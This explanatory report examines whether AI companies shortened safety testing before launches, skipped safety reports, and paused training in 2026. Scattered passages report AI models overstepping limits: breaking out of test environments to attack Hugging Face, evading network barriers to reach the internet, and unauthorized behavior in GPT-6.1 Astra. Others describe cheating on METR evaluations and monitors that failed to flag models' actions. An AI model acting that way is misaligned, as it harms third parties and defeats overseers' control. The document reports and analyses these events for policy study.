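- **A value for what is left.** Some pairs would receive money for the margin that remained after the race. If the final rush happens because the leftover margin is worthless, it should be much smaller in these pairs.
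- **A smaller prize.** In the existing race, the prize of 100 points comes to about 11 points for each expected round, well above the 4 points that the players' current products are worth, which makes this a short race in Han and colleagues' terms. A prize of 10 points would bring the figure down to about 1, and if the prize matters most, players should become much more careful under every kind of end.
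- **Slower news and a head start.** Some players would see their rival's moves only after two or three rounds, which would test how far restraint depends on quick retaliation. Some would start several steps ahead, to show whether a leader spends its lead on safety or uses it to move further ahead.

The experiment would also have to be larger than most so far. If pairs varied as much as Normann and Wallace's did, it would need about 56 pairs for each kind of end to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference in cooperation. Three kinds of end would need about 340 people, roughly the number in the human AI race experiment. Detecting a 10-point difference would take four times as many people, and each of the further changes would add more.

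## Do AI companies cut safety work when a launch date is near?

In laboratory games, people who know when the game will end often stop cooperating shortly before then. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI companies, so the evidence comes from leaks, company documents and outside testers. In two cases at OpenAI, employees said that a launch date had reduced the time for testing or led the company to reject a request for closer monitoring. But the time outside evaluators get with new models has not steadily fallen, and few of the known cases show that a deadline caused the cut in safety work.

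### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a bioweapon. According to a July 2024 Washington Post investigation, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, then compressed the tests into a single week despite complaints from employees.

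A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had agreed not to work that way again. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and promised more time in future. To prepare, the team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

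The fallback plan made a failed test less disruptive, since failure would have meant launching a weaker product on the same date. The plan did not help the advisers who had to interpret the results, and the team warned them in advance that they would have little time.

The one-week figure covers only the Preparedness tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers (testers who try to make a system misbehave) worked on successive versions from early March to late June. Their work started about two months before the launch and continued for more than a month after it. OpenAI also held back some audio and video features at first to continue its safety work. The launch date shortened some of the safety work and delayed some of it until after the release.

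A fixed launch date can squeeze safety testing even at a company without rivals. Final tests can start only when the model is finished, so every delay in training leaves less time for them. Rivalry could explain why the leaders chose an early date or would not move it, but the Post's account does not cover what they expected rivals to do.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The short deadlines applied to both OpenAI's own safety staff and outside groups, according to Windows Central's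 *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. The pressure to move faster came from Google, Meta and xAI, and OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini that same month. When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

Readers can check this account against documents published with each model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has evaluated many of OpenAI's models before release. Most of the testing times below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which compiles them from reports by METR and OpenAI.

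| OpenAI model | Public release | METR's time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks of testing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Access at least 13 days before public release |

METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The last row, for GPT-5.6 Sol, is a minimum. METR (2026) published its findings on that model on 26 June, 13 days before the public launch on 9 July. The US government's concerns about misuse had delayed the launch, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, so some of the 13 days may be due to the government and not to OpenAI.

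METR's evaluation time roughly tripled between September 2024 and August 2025. This is evidence against a steady decline, but it doesn't contradict the Financial Times, whose sources were comparing their own deadlines with the six months for GPT-4. The table covers one company and one evaluator, and an evaluator that a company never invites would not appear in it.

More testing time doesn't guarantee a better result. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR described its evaluation of o3 and o4-mini as relatively short and limited to simple software for letting the models act. It expected more effort to reveal higher performance. METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's unedited written reasoning. Yet its measurement depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which it detected more often than in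 any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time needed for a reliable result may be growing faster than the time evaluators are given.

METR takes no payment for these evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it relies on companies for access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

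### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. In several cases, the card came out well after the model or not at all.

| Model | Public release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six pages after three weeks, a longer report in late June |
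| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | None at launch |

Google gave the public free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing anything about the model's safety testing. Nine days later, Google's head of product for Gemini said the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit, Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety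 Pledge*.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it was "not a frontier model". Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4 without a model card, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* eight days after the launch. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it was "false" that the company had not tested for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated six weeks after the release.

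A missing safety report is only weak evidence that a company skipped the tests. A hurried company is likely to put off the report first, because it can do that without moving the launch date, whereas a bad test result might force a delay. However, a missing report does prevent outsiders from raising objections before the public starts using the model.

The timing of Grok 4.5's launch suggests that competition may have led xAI to skip safety documentation. The company had published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, so it knew how to produce one. Three months later, it launched Grok 4.5 one day before OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.6, according to CNA. Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that the launch came without a card. A rush to get ahead of OpenAI would explain the omission, but so would the company's irregular publication of cards, as with Grok 4.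 The report of the missing card also comes from a minor news site.

### Tests that had to finish on time

In the clearest case from 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next. OpenAI did not shorten the tests, but the employees said it added no further security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, among others.

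An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company takes such reports seriously, had slowed some of its development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The Times had seen messages in which executives gave the release date as a reason for not slowing down, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection.

It is less certain whether the date caused the attack. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off for the test, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Haste might explain why nobody improved the monitoring, but it would not explain why OpenAI left the safeguards off, which was part of the test's design.

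The case also shows a limit of counting the days evaluators get before release, since a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the tests labs publish may not reflect how they use the models. A company could give evaluators a month before every launch and already have used the model internally with little protection.

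David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote in the Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's account is one critic's opinion, but it is based on many launches, while most leaks concern a single bad one. If the hurry is constant, as he describes, there may be no calm period to compare with the final weeks before a launch.

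### A stock market listing as a deadline

Companies usually keep their launch dates private, but a stock market listing is visible well in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidential papers for a listing in June 2026. In September, Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* described the two companies as racing toward their listings while admitting they could lose control of their systems. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site drawing on Reuters, said AI companies were racing to go public before their rivals, as well as to build the best model and secure computing power. Each new capability could help justify the next investment or the listing itself. Investors can see a stronger model more easily than more thorough testing, so a listing rewards progress on capabilities, which competes with safety work for staff and computing power.

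An upcoming sale of shares could also make a company more careful. A serious accident a month before the sale would cost the company more than the same accident a year earlier, because it would have little time to regain investors' trust.

The announced dates were not entirely firm. OpenAI said in June that it had not decided when to go public. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027, possibly sooner. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026, citing safety. Since Friar had already named 2027, safety can explain only part of the delay, and some skeptics thought both companies had financial reasons to wait.

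Anthropic kept to its plan to list in 2026, but its date moved too. In September it was aiming to list a few days before the November midterm elections, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount*. It listed about two weeks after them, in what bankers saw as the last viable week before the holidays, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Anthropic could adjust the date for months, until the approaching holidays made it hard to move.

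Theories of a known end date predict that restraint falls most when nothing follows the date. Friar told OpenAI's staff that a listing "is not a finish line" but another round of fundraising. Anthropic's listing came closer to a last round, because the company indicated that it would probably not sell new shares again for the foreseeable future. Other dates still follow it, however. Most existing shareholders must keep most of their shares for up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027, and the co-founders and largest holders for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Staff who decide when a model is ready will therefore have a personal interest in the share price on publicly known dates.

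Other features of the listing reduce the pressure. The co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders cannot force a launch. Anthropic also came out of the listing with about $230 billion in cash, more than three times what it has to pay within a year under its main purchase and lease commitments, so it can afford to miss a launch date.

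On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" before training and deploying models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Five days later, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios they feared their leaders would put profit before safety. That morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in early trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

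All this shows that Anthropic had a motive to hurry. To find out whether it acted on that motive, someone would have to compare its safety work in the autumn of 2026 with its safety work well after the listing, and only two weeks have passed.

### Other explanations for a short test

Testing may take less time because testers have better tools. When METR evaluated GPT-5, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped show that the model was probably not hiding its abilities and caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But to explain the change that the Financial Times described, automation would have to let testers do six months of work in one week, about 26 times as fast, unless much of the six months was spent waiting. Automated review can also fail. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records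 "super, super unreliable".

Public cases overrepresent badly run tests, because employees rarely contact the press about tests that went well. Pre-release tests also happen shortly before a launch whether or not they are rushed, so the timing of a badly run test doesn't by itself show that the deadline caused the problem.

Suppose a company makes 12 launches and rushes the testing for three of them. If the press reports only those three, readers will see rushed testing before every launch they read about, and the pattern will look complete. They would need to know about the other nine to tell whether competition mattered. If a rival was about to launch in six of the 12 cases, including two of the three with rushed testing, the company would have rushed two of six launches (33 percent) with a rival close behind and one of six (17 percent) without, so the doubled rate would rest on a single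 launch.

Selection also affects comparisons between companies, because most of the detailed accounts concern OpenAI. It may cut safety work more than its rivals do, or its current and former employees may talk more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the Times that OpenAI had very bad security but other companies were not much better.

A deadline's effect on safety work is hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe the same launch without the deadline. OpenAI's testers finished their work on GPT-4o in a week and thought that was enough. Another month of testing might have uncovered a serious fault or confirmed the same result.

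### A causal test from structural biology

The economists Hill and Stein (2025) found a way around this problem in another field. *Race to the Bottom* studies scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams cannot see their rivals' progress, so they don't know when another team will publish and end their chance to be first.

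The field's public database includes objective quality scores for every structure, based on how sharp the data are and how well the model fits them. It also records when each team collected its data and when it submitted the result. Hill and Stein used facts known before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the structure. They call this prediction the project's potential.

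Projects at the 90th percentile of importance were 60 percent more likely to end up in a race than projects at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the more important projects more than two months faster, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. On its own, the lower quality could mean that important proteins are harder to solve.

Hill and Stein therefore compared other labs with publicly funded structural genomics groups, which work on similar proteins but have less reason to race. These groups aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other labs. If quality falls with potential only because important proteins are harder, it should fall just as steeply in the structural genomics groups. The difference in slope between the groups and other labs is the estimated effect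 of competition.

| For each 10 percentile points of potential | Competing labs | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to completion | 24 days less | 17 days more | 41 days less |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

About two fifths of the decline in quality also appears in the genomics groups, which face less pressure, so looking only at the competing labs would overstate how much competition lowers quality. It would also understate how much competition speeds up the work, because scientists under less pressure spend extra time on important proteins. From the least to the most important proteins, competition cut completion time by more than four months and quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider these estimates conservative, since the genomics groups may compete a little too.

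They also ran a survey experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having early results for a project. Those told that a rival was very unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish, and those told that one was very likely said 11. The planned time was about a third shorter, but an index of planned checks was only 3.4 percent lower. The most substantial checks, such as repeating the key experiment, fell by 5 to 10 percent. If AI testers respond the same way, the number of days cut from testing will overstate how much checking they give up. However, these are stated intentions, and only about one in ten of the invited scientists responded.

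The study is evidence against the idea that hiding the end date is enough to protect careful work. That idea depends on rivals being able to retaliate later, which they can't do once a scientist has won by publishing first.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at about $120,000 per protein. OpenAI also relies on later repair when it releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems appear. Robinson objects that advanced AI needs the kind of safeguards found in nuclear power and aviation, where operators cannot wait for an accident to find out what is wrong.

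A similar study of AI launches would need a measure of safety work for every launch, including the uneventful ones, and a comparison group that faces less competition. Minor models would be a poor comparison group because companies examine their most capable models more closely. OpenAI, for example, published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. Comparing such models with frontier models might therefore wrongly suggest that competition leads to more safety reporting.

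Better evidence would come from launches whose dates moved for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. The delay of GPT-5.6 comes close, because the government requested it and OpenAI had not planned for the extra time. But the request arose from fears of misuse, which could have led to more testing whatever the date. There are also few launches to compare. Hill and Stein had more than 20,000 protein structures, while Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches in his time at OpenAI.

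## Do AI companies hold back when rivals may not?

A lab gains time on its rivals by shortening its pre-launch tests and loses time by pausing training or withholding a finished model. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted such a delay in the second half of 2026 without knowing whether their rivals would follow, although they had made more conditional commitments in their written policies.

### Promises that depend on rivals

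In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

If the chance of success were the same in every quarter, the clause's trigger would mean a chance of about 8 percent per quarter, and so a 92 percent chance that the race continues into the next quarter. With Normann and Wallace's payoffs, retaliation can sustain cooperation even when the chance of continuing is only 31 percent. So if an uncertain end preserves restraint, two labs at the trigger point could still deter each other, and neither would need to withdraw. The clause fits better with the view that labs race when the finish is near. Its remedy is to end the contest for the prize, which removes much of the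 danger in Gan's model of three racing labs.

But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and lab leaders tend to think their own lab is the careful one. In December 2026 OpenAI was still competing with every other frontier lab.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework normally requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, needs them during development too. Before adjusting these requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.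 It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause would make a poor threat, although it resembles a mild trigger strategy, because a careless rival loses little when OpenAI relaxes its own safeguards. A better justification is that restraint achieves less once somebody else has created the danger. If a rival's unprotected model already gives a would-be bioweapon maker nine tenths of the help that OpenAI's model could give, OpenAI's safeguards prevent only the last tenth. The firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe race for a similar reason. The clause applies in the same way whether the finish is two years or two weeks away.

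In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to hold back any model it found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. That commitment did not mention rivals. The revision of February 2026 dropped the promise to stop even if rivals continued. It separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and it makes a commitment to delay development conditional on Anthropic being ahead. The policy thus treats a lead as time that can be spent on safety, and it promises much less when Anthropic is level with its rivals.

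*Same Song, New Ticker*, published in the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, and describes this as a pledge the company would never have to keep. The criticism is plausible because unanimous agreement can be unlikely even when each rival would probably join. If five rivals each had an independent 80 percent chance of joining, there would be only a 33 percent chance that all five would join.

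A company can also rewrite a promise before the deadline for keeping it. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Its policy at the time included capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised in the 2023 version. A spokesperson told the publication Obsolete that the older version was outdated.

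### The calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted a way for all labs to slow down together, so that no single lab would have to go first.

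On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become more common until labs shared safety standards. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) took him to mean that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back from further scaling if necessary, but could not make AI safe on its own.

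Six days later, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a worldwide arrangement. In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown pointless because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

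Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step does not slow anyone down, but it is useful because it makes later promises checkable. Amodei proposed slowing down only in the coordinated steps, and said the labs could do so without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. None of these statements committed a company to slowing down. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic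 CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Agreeing on the details proved harder. In October, Altman explained to OpenAI's employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find pacing difficult, and that getting all the frontier developers to agree on how to do it would be harder still.

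### What the labs held back

OpenAI had started slowing down before these exchanges. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

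The second halt came a month later, after a model in training got around OpenAI's network barriers and reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that had become more persistent in completing tasks but too prone to unauthorized behavior. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported.

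Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

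Both companies kept launching products in the same months.

| | Held back | Released |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (August), 11 days of training and testing (September), GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (late September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model (November to January), general release of new frontier models | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |

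Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Together the three companies put out at least ten models in 11 weeks.

The companies therefore held back future models more than current sales. Even the shelved model, GPT-6.1, had a substitute, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and a replacement for GPT-6.1 followed in November. Companies that expected the race to end within weeks would have done the reverse, since a training run that starts in January earns nothing before then. Delaying the next generation while selling the current one suits a company that expects to compete for years.

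One lab's stop also did not lead to another's, unlike in the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026), Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did in August. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 two days after the incident behind OpenAI's September halt. These cases do not refute the model, because the firms in it stop permanently. A rival has little reason to copy a halt that may be over before it can respond.

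### How much the delays cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the six-week delay as a first step toward the rules he wants for the whole industry. He called it substantial because American labs are seldom more than a few months apart and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to twelve months. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's American rivals, or a sixth of a nine-month lead over Chinese labs.

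Progress has also become faster, so a week's delay now means giving up more of it than before. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress would equal about 12 weeks at the old pace, or about 8 to 18 weeks across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times.

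The actual loss is probably smaller than that, because Anthropic can keep improving models it has already pretrained and also benefits from the delay. Much of the security work protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, from theft. Anthropic could lose its lead if a model were stolen, so it would have reason to protect the weights even if it didn't care about public safety.

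The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. If a new model made Anthropic's researchers 10 percent more productive than its predecessor does, waiting 14 days to use it would lose them about a day and a half of work. The wait also doesn't apply to safety, security and alignment research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei describes no outside check on whether the company follows the rule.

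According to the same newsletter, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its listing prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic listed the delay there among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

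OpenAI also says it hurt its competitive position by halting training without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If so, OpenAI went further than one would expect from the clause on rivals in its Preparedness Framework. Neither company has published an estimate of the sales or customers it lost, and each has reason to make its sacrifice sound large.

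### Staff and computing power moved to safety

Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

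Moving existing staff to safety work is a stronger sign of restraint than hiring new staff, because it also takes people away from capabilities work. But some of those moved came from pretraining, where the delay had presumably left less to do, so their transfer takes little from capabilities work until January. Whether they stay on safety work once the next run begins will show if Anthropic has changed its priorities or only filled a gap in its schedule.

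OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security. The system checks models' activity as they produce each piece of text and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

The 20 percent applies only to the activity being monitored. If that activity used 30 percent of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add 6 percent to the total. Monitoring also requires continuing computing power that grows with the activity being monitored, whereas a lab can reuse the results of research. OpenAI has also described large engineering costs and delays from moving its research to more secure systems, and it gave safety and alignment work priority in that move.

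A lab can free up computing power for safety without slowing its capability research by using less of it to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who chooses between taking computing power from customers and taking it from capability research, while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each capability may arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability appears, but also postpones the better service those capabilities would bring.

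In a scenario where full speed would carry a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, customer-funded safety work, done mostly early, cuts the probability to 51 percent. From a starting point of 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

This weakens the excuse that investing in safety while rivals race would make a lab fall behind in capability, because the lab could give up customers instead. But in Gan's model a regulator imposes that cost, whereas a lab acting alone might lose its customers to a rival. A company about to sell shares would find that loss especially hard to accept.

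### Why they held back

The incidents of 2026 gave the labs reason to fear a disaster. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September that their models had hacked other organizations. Amodei wrote in September that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every lab to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

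In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader can slow down while its rival races, provided the leader thinks the danger is high enough. Fear of a shared disaster could therefore explain why a company holds back without any agreement. That explanation fits Anthropic's delay, which Amodei says no incident prompted. Ordinary business self-interest is enough to explain OpenAI's halts. Each followed an incident in OpenAI's own systems, and another one soon afterward would have hurt the company far more than its competitors.

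Expected regulation probably mattered less. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives met President Trump, so it had reason to look responsible that week. But no federal rule required a delay. Trump had rejected a general slowdown, and the agreement that Anthropic and other companies signed with him leaves them to police themselves. Amodei seems to be trying to bring about a law rather than prepare for one. A lab that already follows a rule loses little when the rule becomes compulsory, and gains if its rivals then have to follow it too.

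The suspicion that the restraint was advertising rests on timing. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings kept appearing close to product launches and financing, but cannot prove that anyone planned this. Amodei's September essay came 10 days before the launch of Opus 5.5, and the November essay came 11 days after Anthropic's listing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the November essay, but an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

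The coincidence carries little weight because 70 of the 91 days from September to November were within 11 days of an Anthropic launch, the company's public filing or its listing. Two essays published on random days in those months would both have fallen that close to such an event about 59 percent of the time. The order of events also counts against the idea that Anthropic delayed training to impress buyers of its shares. The prospectus included the delay among its risks before the listing, and Amodei used it as a public example only afterward.

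Reputation can reward restraint in other ways. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practices. If he is right, a lab benefits somewhat from its own caution and has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. He also admits that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then copy the race toward superintelligence as well as the safety practices, and that the practices are still woefully inadequate.

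The two labs that Alberto regards as dominating the frontier held back most visibly, which would make sense if they were far enough ahead to give up some of their lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is what one would expect under Anthropic's February policy if the company believed it was ahead.

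OpenAI may also see less value in being a few weeks early. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested in June that the lab with the most computing power will win if the labs' models keep improving at roughly the same pace, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. On that theory, an 11-day pause does OpenAI little harm while its data centers keep growing.

The evidence is consistent with OpenAI repairing its own faults, and with Anthropic giving up part of its lead to address a danger that its chief executive takes seriously. It does not show how either company would behave if it were behind. Anthropic's decision in January may be more revealing. Google says its Gemini 4 Neon already ranks first on one index of coding agents. If Anthropic believed a rival had overtaken it, it would start training on schedule, even with the safety work unfinished, if its caution had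 depended on being ahead, but it would wait if it feared a shared disaster enough.

### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

Some critics see the calls for pacing as an attempt by leading AI developers to keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and "close the club behind them". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times similarly called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

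Amodei's legislative plan would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so a startup that builds products on other companies' models would be exempt. Tech Trenches replies that a lab trying to reach the frontier would face the same overhead with a fraction of the money. If government tests and resident evaluators cost each lab $200 million a year, that would be about 0.25 percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its listing, but 10 percent of the funds of a newcomer that had raised $2 billion.

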